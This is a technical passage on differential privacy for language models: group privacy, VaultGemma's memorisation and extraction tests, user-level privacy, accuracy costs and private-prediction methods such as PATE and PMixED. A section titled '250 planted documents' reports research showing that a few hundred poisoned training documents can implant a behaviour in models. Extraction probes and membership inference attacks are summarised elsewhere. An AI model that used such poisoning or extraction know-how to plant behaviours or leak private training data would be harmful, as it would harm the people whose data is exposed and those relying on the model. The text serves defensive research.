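A differential privacy guarantee limits the effect of one privacy unit, but the same secret can appear in many units. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna write in Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, that the model essentially doesn't learn a private fact that appears in only one sequence, but will generally be able to provide a fact that appears in many.

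A sequence doesn't always match one document or one person. Google's program cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a 5,000-token medical history would take up about five sequences, and a single sequence could contain messages from several people. Some documents also entered the data more than once because Google weighted its sources by quality. According to the technical report, also titled *VaultGemma*, the program could sample a document up to seven times, though the number was below three for most sources. Each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee.

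### Several copies of one text

Suppose k units contain the same secret. Start with the full dataset, D₀, and remove these units one at a time until D_k contains none of them. Each dataset in the chain is a neighbour of the next. If p_j is the probability that training on D_j produces weights in a set S, applying the definition twice gives

p₀ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · p₂ + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) · p₂ + (1 + e^ε) · δ

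and after k steps

p₀ ≤ e^(kε) · p_k + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

Researchers call this result group privacy. The group's ε is kε, and its δ grows faster than proportionally to k, because each step adds an allowance e^ε times as large as the last. For VaultGemma, with an ε of 2 and a δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the bound weakens quickly as k grows. The table's last column shows the limit on an attacker's chance of guessing Anna Berg's ten-digit phone number in one try.

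| Sequences containing the number | ε | Largest factor, e^ε | δ | Limit on one guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 21 million |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 7,100 |
| 13 | 26 | 196 billion | Above 1 | None |

A phone number that appears seven times in the training data is still fairly safe, but a six-digit code repeated that often is not. At thirteen copies, δ is above 1, so the bound no longer limits what the model can reveal about the repeated text.

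Like basic composition, this formula is pessimistic for DP-SGD. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, replaced it with an exact calculation. If each of k copies enters a batch with probability q, the number of copies in the batch follows a binomial distribution, and each copy adds at most C to the sum of gradients. The accountant therefore compares Gaussian noise centred at zero with Gaussian noise centred at this random number of copies, and combines the results over all the steps. In Ganesh's test, with 2,000 steps and a 1% sampling rate, ε grew almost in proportion to group size. With the generic method it grew exponentially, and at a noise multiplier of 1, standard software reported an infinite ε for groups of nine or more.

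A rough version of this calculation for VaultGemma's settings gives seven copies an ε of about 6 or 7, with δ still at 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Together, the copies could make a result between 400 and 1,100 times as probable, instead of 1.2 million times. Most of the remaining risk comes from the small chance that two copies fall in the same batch, where their gradients add up.

### Two tests of VaultGemma

Google tested whether VaultGemma would reproduce its training text. Its researchers took about a million samples from across the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and compared its output with the next 50. They looked for exact copies and for near-copies, with up to 10% of the tokens changed. They found neither, although every earlier Gemma model had shown some memorisation. Google writes on the model's information page that this "strongly validates" private training as a way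 to prevent a model from retaining individual examples.

Finding no memorised sequences in a million samples means, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about three in a million. If the samples represented the whole dataset, up to 38,000 of its 12.7 billion sequences could still be memorised. The sampling also favoured text that occurs only once, which even models trained without differential privacy rarely reproduce.

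Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, looked for text that was more likely to leak. They started with 15,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Each passage occurred there at least five times, and its first 50 tokens always had the same continuation. They excluded passages whose endings only repeated a few words or copied the beginning, which left 14,460 after conversion to VaultGemma's tokens.

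VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, a model of the same size with no privacy protection, and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which is also unprotected and has about twice as many weights. When Diwan and colleagues allowed five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6%. With endings of 75 tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma still completed 4.3%.

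Private training probably accounts for some of the difference between the models, but the experiment can't show how much. Gemma 2 2B is larger, Llama was trained on different data, and VaultGemma is a weaker model in general, which alone might make it complete fewer passages.

Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't confirm that the passages were in it. They also cite earlier evidence that models can complete text word for word without having trained on it. For example, a model that has seen many similar software licences may finish a new one. That doesn't explain one of their examples, in which VaultGemma received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of characters, and produced the second half. A random guess would be right about once in 10²⁴ tries, so the model had almost certainly trained on that string.

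None of this breaks the guarantee, and group privacy helps explain why. Suppose all 14,460 passages were as unpredictable as the hash and each had appeared in exactly seven training sequences. Even the generic bound would then allow fewer than one successful completion on average, but VaultGemma made about 1,100. Nearly all the completed passages must therefore have been partly predictable or have appeared in more than seven sequences. Both are plausible. A passage with five copies in the Pile may have many more on the web, and Google's program could have sampled each copy several times.

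Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "Email address of Alice is". Two answers contained details that matched a real person, and one of these gave an employee's full name, employer and email address. The researchers don't treat this as proof of memorisation. The evidence is also weaker than it would be with 200 different prompts. They combined six templates with ten first names, so there were at most 60 different prompts, and repeating one would give the same answer because they always took the model's most probable answer.

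The results of the two tests are consistent, because Google's samples were mostly the kind of text that the guarantee covers well, while Diwan and colleagues chose text for which it gives only weak protection.

### One person, many records

A developer can strengthen the guarantee with user-level privacy, which treats everything one person contributed as the privacy unit. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes this as often the most straightforward and meaningful choice. Sinha and McKenna agree that it would be better than protecting sequences when the developer knows who contributed which data. Usually nobody knows this for text collected from across the web.

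Record-level privacy gives the weakest guarantee to the people who contribute the most records, and contributions can be very uneven. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) treats each sender in the Enron emails as one privacy unit. The median sender had two records, but one had 5,049. Even with an ε of 0.01 per record, the generic bound would give that sender an ε of about 50.

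There are two main ways to train with user-level privacy. The simpler method limits each person to k records, then runs ordinary DP-SGD with enough noise to protect any group of k records. The other method samples people instead of records. For each person in the batch, the program averages the gradients of several of their records and clips the average to a length of at most C. One person can then change the batch's sum by at most C, however many records they have.

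*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) explains that averaging a person's gradients before clipping can also reduce the noise. If the person's records push the model in different directions, the average gradient is shorter than the individual ones, so the developer can choose a smaller clipping threshold C. This advantage disappears if the records all push the same way.

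Chua and colleagues compared the two methods by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token; lower is better. On the Enron emails with ε = 1, sampling people gave 33.4 and limiting records gave 33.5. With ε = 8, the figures were 28.3 and 28.5. The differences between the methods are small compared with the effect of the noise, since the same model reached about 18.6 without it.

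Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, write that user-level privacy requires significantly more noise than record-level privacy, and that the problem gets worse as models grow. One reason is that a dataset has fewer users than records. The Enron training set has about 240,000 records but only about 18,000 senders, so each sender makes up a larger share of the data than a single record does and is harder to hide. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) warns of a major drop in performance when there are few people in the dataset, and notes that studies of user-level privacy commonly use datasets with hundreds of thousands of people.

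The limit on each person's records also needs care, because a high limit requires more noise to protect the few people who reach it, while a low one discards much of the data. Ganesh and Charles found that the median number of records per person worked well as the limit for the method that samples records. They fine-tuned a model with 350 million weights on questions and answers from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, and on news articles. In both cases, private fine-tuning improved on the original model. Sampling people usually worked better than sampling records, except on the news articles with stricter privacy or little computing power.

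Some records belong to more than one person. An email has a sender and at least one recipient, and a group chat may have dozens of members. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) define user-level privacy for such data and look for a large set of records in which nobody appears too often. A greedy method, which builds the set step by step, did about as well as more elaborate ones in most of their tests. But the developer still needs a list of the people connected with each record.

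Phones make this easier, because the data on each phone can be treated as one unit. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google now trains models for its Gboard keyboard. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it to secure hardware, which can decrypt it only for training programs that Google has published in advance. Because all the data is in one place, the program can spread each phone's contributions evenly. For an English model, each phone's data was used in at most three of 5,000 training rounds, compared with up to eight under the previous system, so the same guarantee needed much less noise.

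Google tested the new model on 3.5 million phones and found no meaningful change in typing speed or in how often people corrected its suggestions. The new model's privacy loss was about a third of the previous model's on a scale related to Rényi divergence, which corresponds to an ε of about 4.4 instead of 7.9 with a δ of 10⁻⁹. The largest model that Daly and colleagues have trained this way has ten million weights, about a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. The guarantee also applies to each phone rather than each person, so someone with two phones counts as two units.

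### Secrets that several people share

Protecting everything a person wrote doesn't necessarily protect what others wrote about them. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who texts her friend Bob about her divorce. Bob replies with a question about custody of the children, then tells Charlie. If a developer deleted all of Alice's messages, Bob's would still reveal the divorce. In the Enron emails, Brown and colleagues found an employee sharing with a colleague the social security number of his wife, who didn't work there and had sent no emails.

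Differential privacy handles some of these cases better than deletion, because the developer doesn't have to recognise the secret or know whose it is. If the social security number occurs in only one email, a guarantee for single emails limits what the model can reveal about it, even though it belongs to someone else. Alice's divorce appears in messages from two people, so the protection is weaker but may still be useful. With a user-level ε of 2, the group bound gives an ε of 4, so their messages together can make a result at most about 55 times as probable, apart from δ.

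The protection disappears when a large group shares the secret. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, and discussed them privately for over a year before publishing. If a model had trained on their emails with a user-level ε of 2, the group's ε would be above 600. To keep the group's ε at 2, the developer would need an ε of less than 0.007 per person. Removing duplicates wouldn't help either, because the journalists described the same facts in different words.

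Brown and colleagues argue that there is no number of people beyond which shared information stops being private. But if 300 people's emails mention a suspect's name and another 300 mention that smoking causes heart disease, differential privacy gives both facts the same protection. A developer can choose a stricter ε to protect larger groups, but the model will also learn less of the knowledge those groups share.

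### 250 planted documents

Group privacy limits both how much a set of records can influence a model and how much the model reveals about them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that planting about 250 documents in the training data was enough to implant a behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number needed stayed roughly the same even though the larger models trained on much more text.

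Suppose each planted document filled one sequence and the training run had VaultGemma's guarantee. The group's ε would be 500, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor with 218 digits. The group's δ would exceed 1 by the thirteenth document, so the bound would rule out nothing. Even a stricter ε of 0.1 per sequence would give the group an ε of 25. Keeping the group's ε at 2 would require an ε of 0.008 per sequence.

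Private training might still prevent the behaviour even when the bound is useless. The models in the study were trained without differential privacy, and clipping and noise might considerably weaken the effect of 250 documents. A developer can't tell from the stated ε whether they would, and would have to run an experiment to find out.

### Pre-training data outside the guarantee

Many developers train a model on public text without differential privacy and use DP-SGD only when they fine-tune it on private records. The ε then covers only the fine-tuning records, because the privacy calculation treats the original weights as fixed. If the original model memorised Anna Berg's phone number from a web page, private fine-tuning doesn't erase it, and the model can reveal the number even though the stated ε is correct.

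VaultGemma's technical report cites a 2024 paper by Tramèr and colleagues for the objection that calling a model "private" can create a false sense of security when only its fine-tuning was differentially private. The risk is greater when the developer releases the weights. A hospital that uses differential privacy to fine-tune a public model on patient notes can still limit what the model reveals about each note, but it shouldn't describe the whole model as private.

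Text on the public web can also be private. Brown and colleagues point out that people sometimes publish others' personal details to harm them, and that a public post on social media may be meant only for acquaintances. A language model can make such details easier to find. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text explicitly intended for the general public. A large collection of web pages is unlikely to meet that standard.

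Google avoided most of this problem by training VaultGemma privately from the start. However, the guarantee does not cover the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, because it came from earlier Gemma models and Google built it without differential privacy. Its vocabulary of 256,000 entries could in principle reveal something about the text used to build it, though a string usually has to be common to get its own entry.

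A developer can also fine-tune VaultGemma with differential privacy, so that both pretraining and fine-tuning have a guarantee. For a record that appears in both stages, the two ε values add up.

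## How much accuracy does the bound cost, and on which records?

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one record, whether or not the record is sensitive, so accuracy drops most on patterns that occur in only one or a few records.

### One-off examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why an accurate model may have to fit rare records. Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many small types, such as photographs of one bird species in one kind of setting. A few types are common, but many appear in the training data only once. Some of these one-off examples belong to types that will make up about 1/n of future cases, where n is the number of training examples, so learning them improves accuracy. Others belong to types so rare that they will probably never appear again. A learner can't distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so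 the most accurate learner fits them all.

Feldman proves that, on average,

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ · (number of one-off training examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ (tau) is the expected share of future cases that belong to a given type seen exactly once. In one of his examples, 50,000 training examples come from 50,000 types, and the frequency of the i-th most common type is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their type, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally likely labels, a model that guesses on these gets 90% wrong. This adds about 7 percentage points to an error rate that could have been 15%.

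A private learner can't avoid this loss of accuracy. Suppose the training data contains one photograph of an unusual bird, and the other records give no clue which of 1,000 species it belongs to. An ordinary model can memorise the label and apply it to similar photographs. Feldman's theorem limits a private model's chance of correctly labelling even the training photograph to at most e^ε/1,000 + δ. At ε = 2 that is 0.74%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The same formula limits an attacker's chance of guessing a secret, because a model that reliably gives the right label reveals that label.

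The limit weakens quickly with more examples or fewer labels. At ε = 2, the group privacy bound allows 40% accuracy with three photographs of the bird and 100% with four. If there were only ten possible species, the bound would allow 74% with one photograph and 100% with two.

Feldman assumes that a model can't infer a one-off example's label from the other types. Real networks often can, because types share features, and a model trained on public data may already recognize the bird. The accuracy loss is also close to zero if every type is either common or far rarer than 1/n, because ignoring the one-offs then barely lowers accuracy. More data also reduces the loss. In another of Feldman's examples, with 5,000 types, ten labels and a privacy limit equivalent to ε = 1.8, it falls from 3.5 percentage points with 10,000 training examples to 1.5 with 50,000.

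Feldman and Zhang's experiments on memorised images support the theory. Feldman also cites work by Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot in which the images that private models got wrong were mostly outliers or atypical. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them. If so, the loss of accuracy would extend beyond the rare types.

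### Storing irrelevant detail

To be accurate, a model must sometimes store much more about a training record than its label. Someone who sees a single photograph of a rare bird on a red fence can't tell whether the bird is usually found near red things. With ten photographs, they could see that the fence was a coincidence. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for some tasks, an accurate model must store such details even when they are irrelevant.

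In one of their tasks, each type has its own string of random bits. A training example shows the string up to a random cut-off point, and the model must later predict the bit that follows another cut-off point. An example from a 1,000-bit string contains about 500 bits on average. By their formula for a type seen once, any learner within one percentage point of the best possible accuracy must store about 430 of those 500 bits, although it later has to predict only one of them.

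In a related task, each example mixes features that identify its type with random features. Brown and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on synthetic data of this kind. By querying the trained models, they recovered on average more than 97% of the bits in examples that were the only one of their type.

Differential privacy limits how much information a model can hold about its training records, so a private learner can't match the best accuracy on tasks that require storing some of those records. Brown and colleagues describe the records that would need to be stored as "unique samples from small subpopulations", which are also the most likely to be sensitive.

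The theorem assumes that the types are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images. They expect a weaker version to hold without that assumption. The need to memorise also depends on the amount of data. With 50,000 equally common types and 50,000 examples, about 37% of the examples are one-offs. With a million examples, there would almost certainly be none, and the model could discard the coincidences. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* says it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

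### VaultGemma's scores

The technical report *VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, which has about the same number of weights and no privacy protection, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B, ε = 2 | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | About 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
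| SocialIQA | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA | About 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

ARC-E consists of the easier questions from a set of multiple-choice school science exams. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description of an everyday event. SocialIQA contains questions about people's motives and reactions. TriviaQA contains general knowledge questions without answer options, so the model has to produce the answer itself.

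Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma used the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2, so some of the gap between it and Gemma 3 may come from that rather than from private training.

VaultGemma loses the most on TriviaQA. If we subtract the score expected from guessing, it keeps about 80% of Gemma 3's performance on SocialIQA, 58% on ARC-E, 39% on HellaSwag and 28% on TriviaQA. A likely reason is that many trivia facts appear in few training sequences, while nearly every sequence contains examples of grammar and many describe how people behave. The benchmark scores alone can't confirm this explanation.

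By a rough calculation, about 50 sequences would have to push VaultGemma's weights in the same direction to match the noise added during training. Each sequence enters about four batches and adds at most C to the sum of gradients each time, or 4C in total. The noise at each of the 100,000 steps has a standard deviation of 0.614C in any given direction, so the total noise has a standard deviation of about 194C. This calculation ignores changes in the learning rate and the way other records correct random errors, so the true number could be quite different.

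Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They had VaultGemma write encyclopedia articles and found more factual errors than in articles by several unprotected Gemma models, including the larger Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same data. They also trained other models on data in which they varied how often a fact appeared. A privately trained model learned a fact only after it had recurred several times, and with stricter privacy budgets it didn't learn the fact even at the highest frequencies they tried.

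Private models can also make up details they haven't learned instead of leaving them out. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, which makes a wrong name or date more likely. A hospital that uses private training to protect its patients' records could therefore end up with a model that invents more medical details.

### Data, computing power and ε

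A developer can reduce these losses by collecting more data, using more computing power or accepting a larger ε. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* describes how the three interact through the noise-batch ratio, σ/B, which is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size. This ratio measures the noise in the average gradient in units of C. McKenna and colleagues used their test runs to predict a model's loss from its size, the number of training steps and this ratio. A developer can use a privacy accountant to calculate the ratio for any ε, dataset size and batch size.

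With small batches, more data or a larger ε does little to lower the ratio, because the noise multiplier can't fall far without destroying the guarantee. With very large batches, the noise multiplier has to rise in step with the batch size, so the ratio levels off at roughly a constant times

√(T · ln(1/δ)) / (nε)

where T is the number of steps and n the number of records. At that point larger batches no longer help, but doubling either n or ε halves the noise. McKenna and colleagues accordingly found diminishing returns from increasing only one of the three, and steady improvement from increasing computing power together with either ε or the amount of data.

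The developer also has to divide the computing power between a larger model and more training. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token processed. With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, a good private run usually processes between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per weight, while the standard advice for ordinary training is 20. VaultGemma processed about 53,000 tokens per weight, counting repeats.

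In private training, extra computing power eventually stops improving the model. With 100 million records and ε = 1, for example, the predicted loss levels off at about 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million weights. To train a model with a billion weights efficiently, McKenna and colleagues suggest using one sequence from each of a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. They note that without privacy, a developer would use the same computing power to train a model of about 20 billion weights.

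The experiments used fairly small models that fill in missing words, so predictions for today's much larger chatbots are extrapolations. But Google used an improved version of the method to plan VaultGemma, and the predicted loss was within 1% of the actual loss.

### The cost of private fine-tuning

Private fine-tuning usually loses less accuracy than private training from scratch, because the model has already learned the language and many facts from data the guarantee doesn't cover. The fair measure is how much of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning remains when the fine-tuning is private.

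Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, fine-tuned a code-completion model with four billion weights on internal code from the software company JetBrains, both with and without differential privacy. The private version had an ε of about 30. On a measure of textual overlap with the correct code, the model scored 69.3 before fine-tuning, 75.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 74.8 after private fine-tuning, so private fine-tuning kept 92% of the improvement. On a quality score assigned by another language model, the corresponding scores were 0.676, 0.753 and 0.730, so it kept about 70%.

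Grigorenko and colleagues call the remaining difference between the private and ordinary models statistically insignificant. That fits the overlap score, but the gap in the quality score is many times larger than the reported margins of error. The ordinary model used eight million training examples, while the private one used only 80,000 because more would have exceeded the privacy budget, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of noise from the effect of having less data. An ε of 30 gives almost no formal protection, though the AUC of the membership inference attack they tried fell from 0.90 to 0.61.

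New facts are harder to learn privately than a company's coding style. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on AI and science that were not in GPT-J's original training data. They then gave the model the titles of those 355 articles, split its answers into individual claims and used another model to check each claim against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of correct claims.

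| Topics | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | ε = 16 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and models | 32.9 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 31.6 |
| Science | 52.1 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 53.5 |

On the AI topics, private fine-tuning with ε = 8 brought no improvement. Most of these products didn't exist when GPT-J was first trained, but its original training data probably covered many of the scientific concepts. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably harm GPT-J's recall of facts from that earlier training. Human raters often disagreed with the automatic checks, but they too found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles, even at ε = 16.

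Developers often report perplexity instead, which can hide such errors. In the same experiments, the private model often had lower perplexity on a topic than the ordinary one but got more facts wrong. Mivule found that a model fine-tuned privately on made-up clinical records had a perplexity of about 120 on general text, compared with 180 for the ordinary model. But the ordinary model had overfitted, so a better-tuned one might have reversed the result.

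*PrivMedChat* (2026) gives a more typical result for a medical chatbot. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its perplexity from 37.3 to 20.0, and private training lowered it to between 24.3 and 25.3. Models with ε from 1 to 7 scored nearly the same on measures of overlap with reference answers. A strict privacy budget may reduce accuracy only slightly here, or these measures may not detect the kind of factual errors that Ramesh and colleagues found.

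### Uneven losses

Average scores can also hide large losses for small groups. Feldman gives an example with 60,000 records, 50,000 from one group and 10,000 from another. Each group has 5,000 types of case and an equally hard task. With the privacy limit from his earlier example, error rises by 1.5 percentage points in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller. A group can also lose more accuracy because its members are more varied. If two groups each supply 50,000 records but one has 25,000 types of case and the other 5,000, the more varied group loses about twice as much accuracy.

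In 2019 experiments by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, differentially private training reduced accuracy more for groups with less training data. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) derives this pattern for DP-SGD in a simplified theoretical setting, where the loss on rare data is at least as high as on common data. On a test of medical questions, the private models in *PrivMedChat* favoured the most common answer, while the non-private models gave balanced predictions.

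These losses also fall on patients from large demographic groups who have a rare combination of symptoms. Some patients from small groups may be less affected because they have a common illness that the model handles well. Developers who compare accuracy only by age or ethnicity could miss the losses among patients with unusual symptoms.

Feldman suggests using a weaker privacy limit for groups that would otherwise lose more accuracy. Those groups would then face a greater risk of disclosure, which may be hard to justify if they are already vulnerable.

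### Decisions that depend on the noise

Even when average accuracy is good, the noise can determine the outcome for an individual. For *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained 5,000 private logistic regression models on the same medical records, changing only the random noise. Without privacy, logistic regression has a single best solution, so any disagreement between the models came from the noise.

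One record described a 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour. About 84% of the models trained with ε = 2.5 classified the tumour correctly. With ε = 0.5, 58% did, and 42% classified it as benign. A clinic that trained one such model would have had no sign that another training run could give the opposite answer.

For output perturbation, the probability of a positive decision has an exact formula. If f is the weight vector from ordinary training and each weight gets Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a person with features x gets a positive decision with probability

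Φ( f·x / (σ‖x‖) )

In the earlier example of output perturbation, with 100,000 records and ε = 0.5, σ was about 0.021. For a person whose feature vector has length 1, the noise reverses the decision 32% of the time if the score f·x is 0.01, and about once in a million runs if it is 0.1. Under this method, the noise mainly affects people near the decision boundary, and more data narrows the range of scores at risk. With other methods, Kulynych and colleagues found that even some confident predictions could change.

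In data on women's choice of contraception, predictions for women aged 16 to 30 depended more on the noise than predictions for those between 30 and 40. The difference shrank at the strictest privacy settings because the noise largely determined the predictions for every age group.

Private models can disagree strongly about some individuals even when their overall accuracy is high. In a test with artificial data, Kulynych and colleagues found such disagreement among models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best possible. They recommend that developers retrain a model many times to measure how much its decisions vary before using it in medicine or lending. As with tuning, publishing the results of these runs or choosing a model from them uses more of the privacy budget.

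## Can the noise go on a model's answers instead of its weights?

Training with DP-SGD lowers a model's accuracy partly because the guarantee has to hold against someone who has the weights. A company that keeps its model on a server and returns only answers could instead train it in the ordinary way and add randomness to each answer. Dwork and Feldman formalised this approach in 2018 as private prediction. The definition of differential privacy stays the same, but it now applies to the whole series of answers, including answers to questions that users choose after seeing earlier ones.

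An answer has far fewer numbers to add noise to than a set of weights. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, point out that an image classifier may have millions of weights but choose among only 1,000 classes. The sensitivity can still be high. Feldman and Zhang found images that a classifier labelled correctly only if it had trained on them. Nobody can list in advance every question whose answer depends on one record in this way, so the server would have to add enough noise to hide a complete change of answer every time.

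### A vote among separate models

In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) used voting to reduce the sensitivity. Their method, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), is a form of sample-and-aggregate. The developer splits the records into separate groups, for example 250, and trains one model, called a teacher, on each. To answer a question, the server counts the teachers' votes for each label, adds Laplace noise to every count, and returns the label with the highest noisy count.

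Changing one record affects only one teacher, and that teacher has one vote however much it changes. If the vote moves to another label, the first label's count falls by 1 and the other's rises by 1. With noise of scale λ, each can change the probability of an answer by a factor of at most e^(1/λ), so the ε of one answer is 2/λ.

With a scale of 4, ε is 0.5. Suppose 200 teachers label a scan as malignant and 50 label it as benign. The probability that the noise reverses a lead of g votes between two labels is

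(2 + g/λ) / (4 · e^(g/λ))

For a lead of 150 votes, this probability is about 5 in 10 million billion, so the majority practically always wins. If the vote is 126 to 124, the probability is 38%. Changing one record could make that vote 125 to 125, which raises the probability of "benign" from 38% to 50%. The increase is a factor of 1.3, within the limit of e^0.5, or about 1.65.

Splitting the data makes each teacher less accurate. On MNIST's handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues' 250 teachers had an average accuracy of 83.9%. Their noisy vote was 93.2% accurate, compared with 99.2% for one model trained on all the data. With more teachers, the winning answer leads by more votes, so the result can withstand more noise, but beyond some number each teacher has too little data to learn from.

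### Every answer spends budget

At ε = 0.5 per answer, basic composition gives a total ε of 2 after four answers and 50 after a hundred. The server can lower the total by adding more noise to each answer, but giving a million answers with a total ε of 2 and a δ of one in a million would require a noise scale of more than 5,000 votes under advanced composition. With 250 teachers, that much noise would make nearly every answer random. A model trained with DP-SGD can give any number of answers without increasing ε, because its answers are post-processing.

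Papernot and colleagues avoided the problem by using the vote only to label a small set of public data, then training a new model, the student, on that data. Users can query the student without limit, and the developer can publish its weights, because the noisy votes were the student's only source of information about the private records. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) keeps this design, in which the number of queries to the teachers is fixed. The teachers must stay hidden because they were trained without privacy protection, and *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) warns that exposing their internals could compromise privacy.

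For MNIST, 100 answers were enough to train a student with 98.0% accuracy at ε = 2.04. For a collection of photographed house numbers, the student needed 1,000 answers and reached 90.7% accuracy at ε = 8.19, compared with 92.8% without privacy. Advanced composition would have given ε values of about 5.8 and 26. Papernot and colleagues got lower values by counting less privacy loss for lopsided votes, whose outcome is almost certain whether or not any one record is present. But an ε calculated from the actual votes depends on the private records, so publishing it can reveal something about them. The reported values don't include the noise that would make them safe to publish.

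### Private text

A language model's reply counts as hundreds of answers, because the model chooses each token separately. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024) report in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* that an earlier method, which blended a model's output with random tokens, needed an ε of about 60 to be practical. Their method, PMixED, blends in the output of a public model instead.

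The developer splits the private text into separate groups and fine-tunes a copy of the public model on each. For every token, the server picks a few of these copies at random. It mixes each copy's probabilities for the next token with the public model's, giving the private copy as much weight as it can while keeping the mixture within a fixed Rényi divergence of the public model. It then averages the mixtures and draws a token from the result. All the mixtures are close to the public model, so removing one copy changes the average very little. Drawing the token at random provides the randomness that differential privacy requires, so the server doesn't add noise. The proof doesn't cover always choosing the most probable token, which could leak more.

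Flemings and colleagues tested PMixED with 80 copies of GPT-2 and a total ε of 8, divided equally among 1,024 tokens. On Wikipedia text, the public model had a perplexity of 38.6, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 25.1. PMixED reached 32.0, about half of that improvement and one point better than DP-SGD. Its guarantee in this test was also stronger than DP-SGD's, since it protects each whole group of records. But PMixED's budget runs out after 1,024 tokens, about two pages of text, while the DP-SGD model can keep generating text. Flemings and colleagues call the query budget perhaps the method's biggest limitation.

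The same team's *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) uses less of the privacy budget. If the private models differ too much from the public one on a question, the public model answers alone. For the other questions, the method counts the actual privacy loss, which is often much smaller than the worst case.

### Fitting the noise to disagreement

PATE adds the same amount of noise whether or not the teachers agree, because differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset. PAC privacy gives up this worst-case requirement. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) takes the name from "probably approximately correct" learning theory. The developer specifies a probability distribution for the secret data, and the guarantee limits an attacker's chance of inferring something about that data from the published result. A computer can find the necessary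 noise without knowing the sensitivity, by running the program on many datasets from the distribution and measuring how much the output varies.

Zhu and colleagues applied this to classifiers. They arrange a pool of records into 128 subsets, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and train a model on each subset. The server then picks one subset at random as the real training set. The attacker may know every record in the pool and all 128 subsets, but not which one the server picked. Before anyone asks a question, each record therefore has a 50% chance of being in the real training set.

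For each question, the server computes the answers of all 128 models. If they agree, the answer can't reveal which subset is real, and the server returns it without noise. If they disagree, the server adds Gaussian noise to the real model's answer and returns the label with the highest score. The amount of noise depends on mutual information, which measures how much the answers change an attacker's beliefs about the secret on average. When the models' answers differ along a single direction with variance v, noise of variance s² limits the mutual information to v/(2s²). The server therefore sets

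s² = v / (2b)

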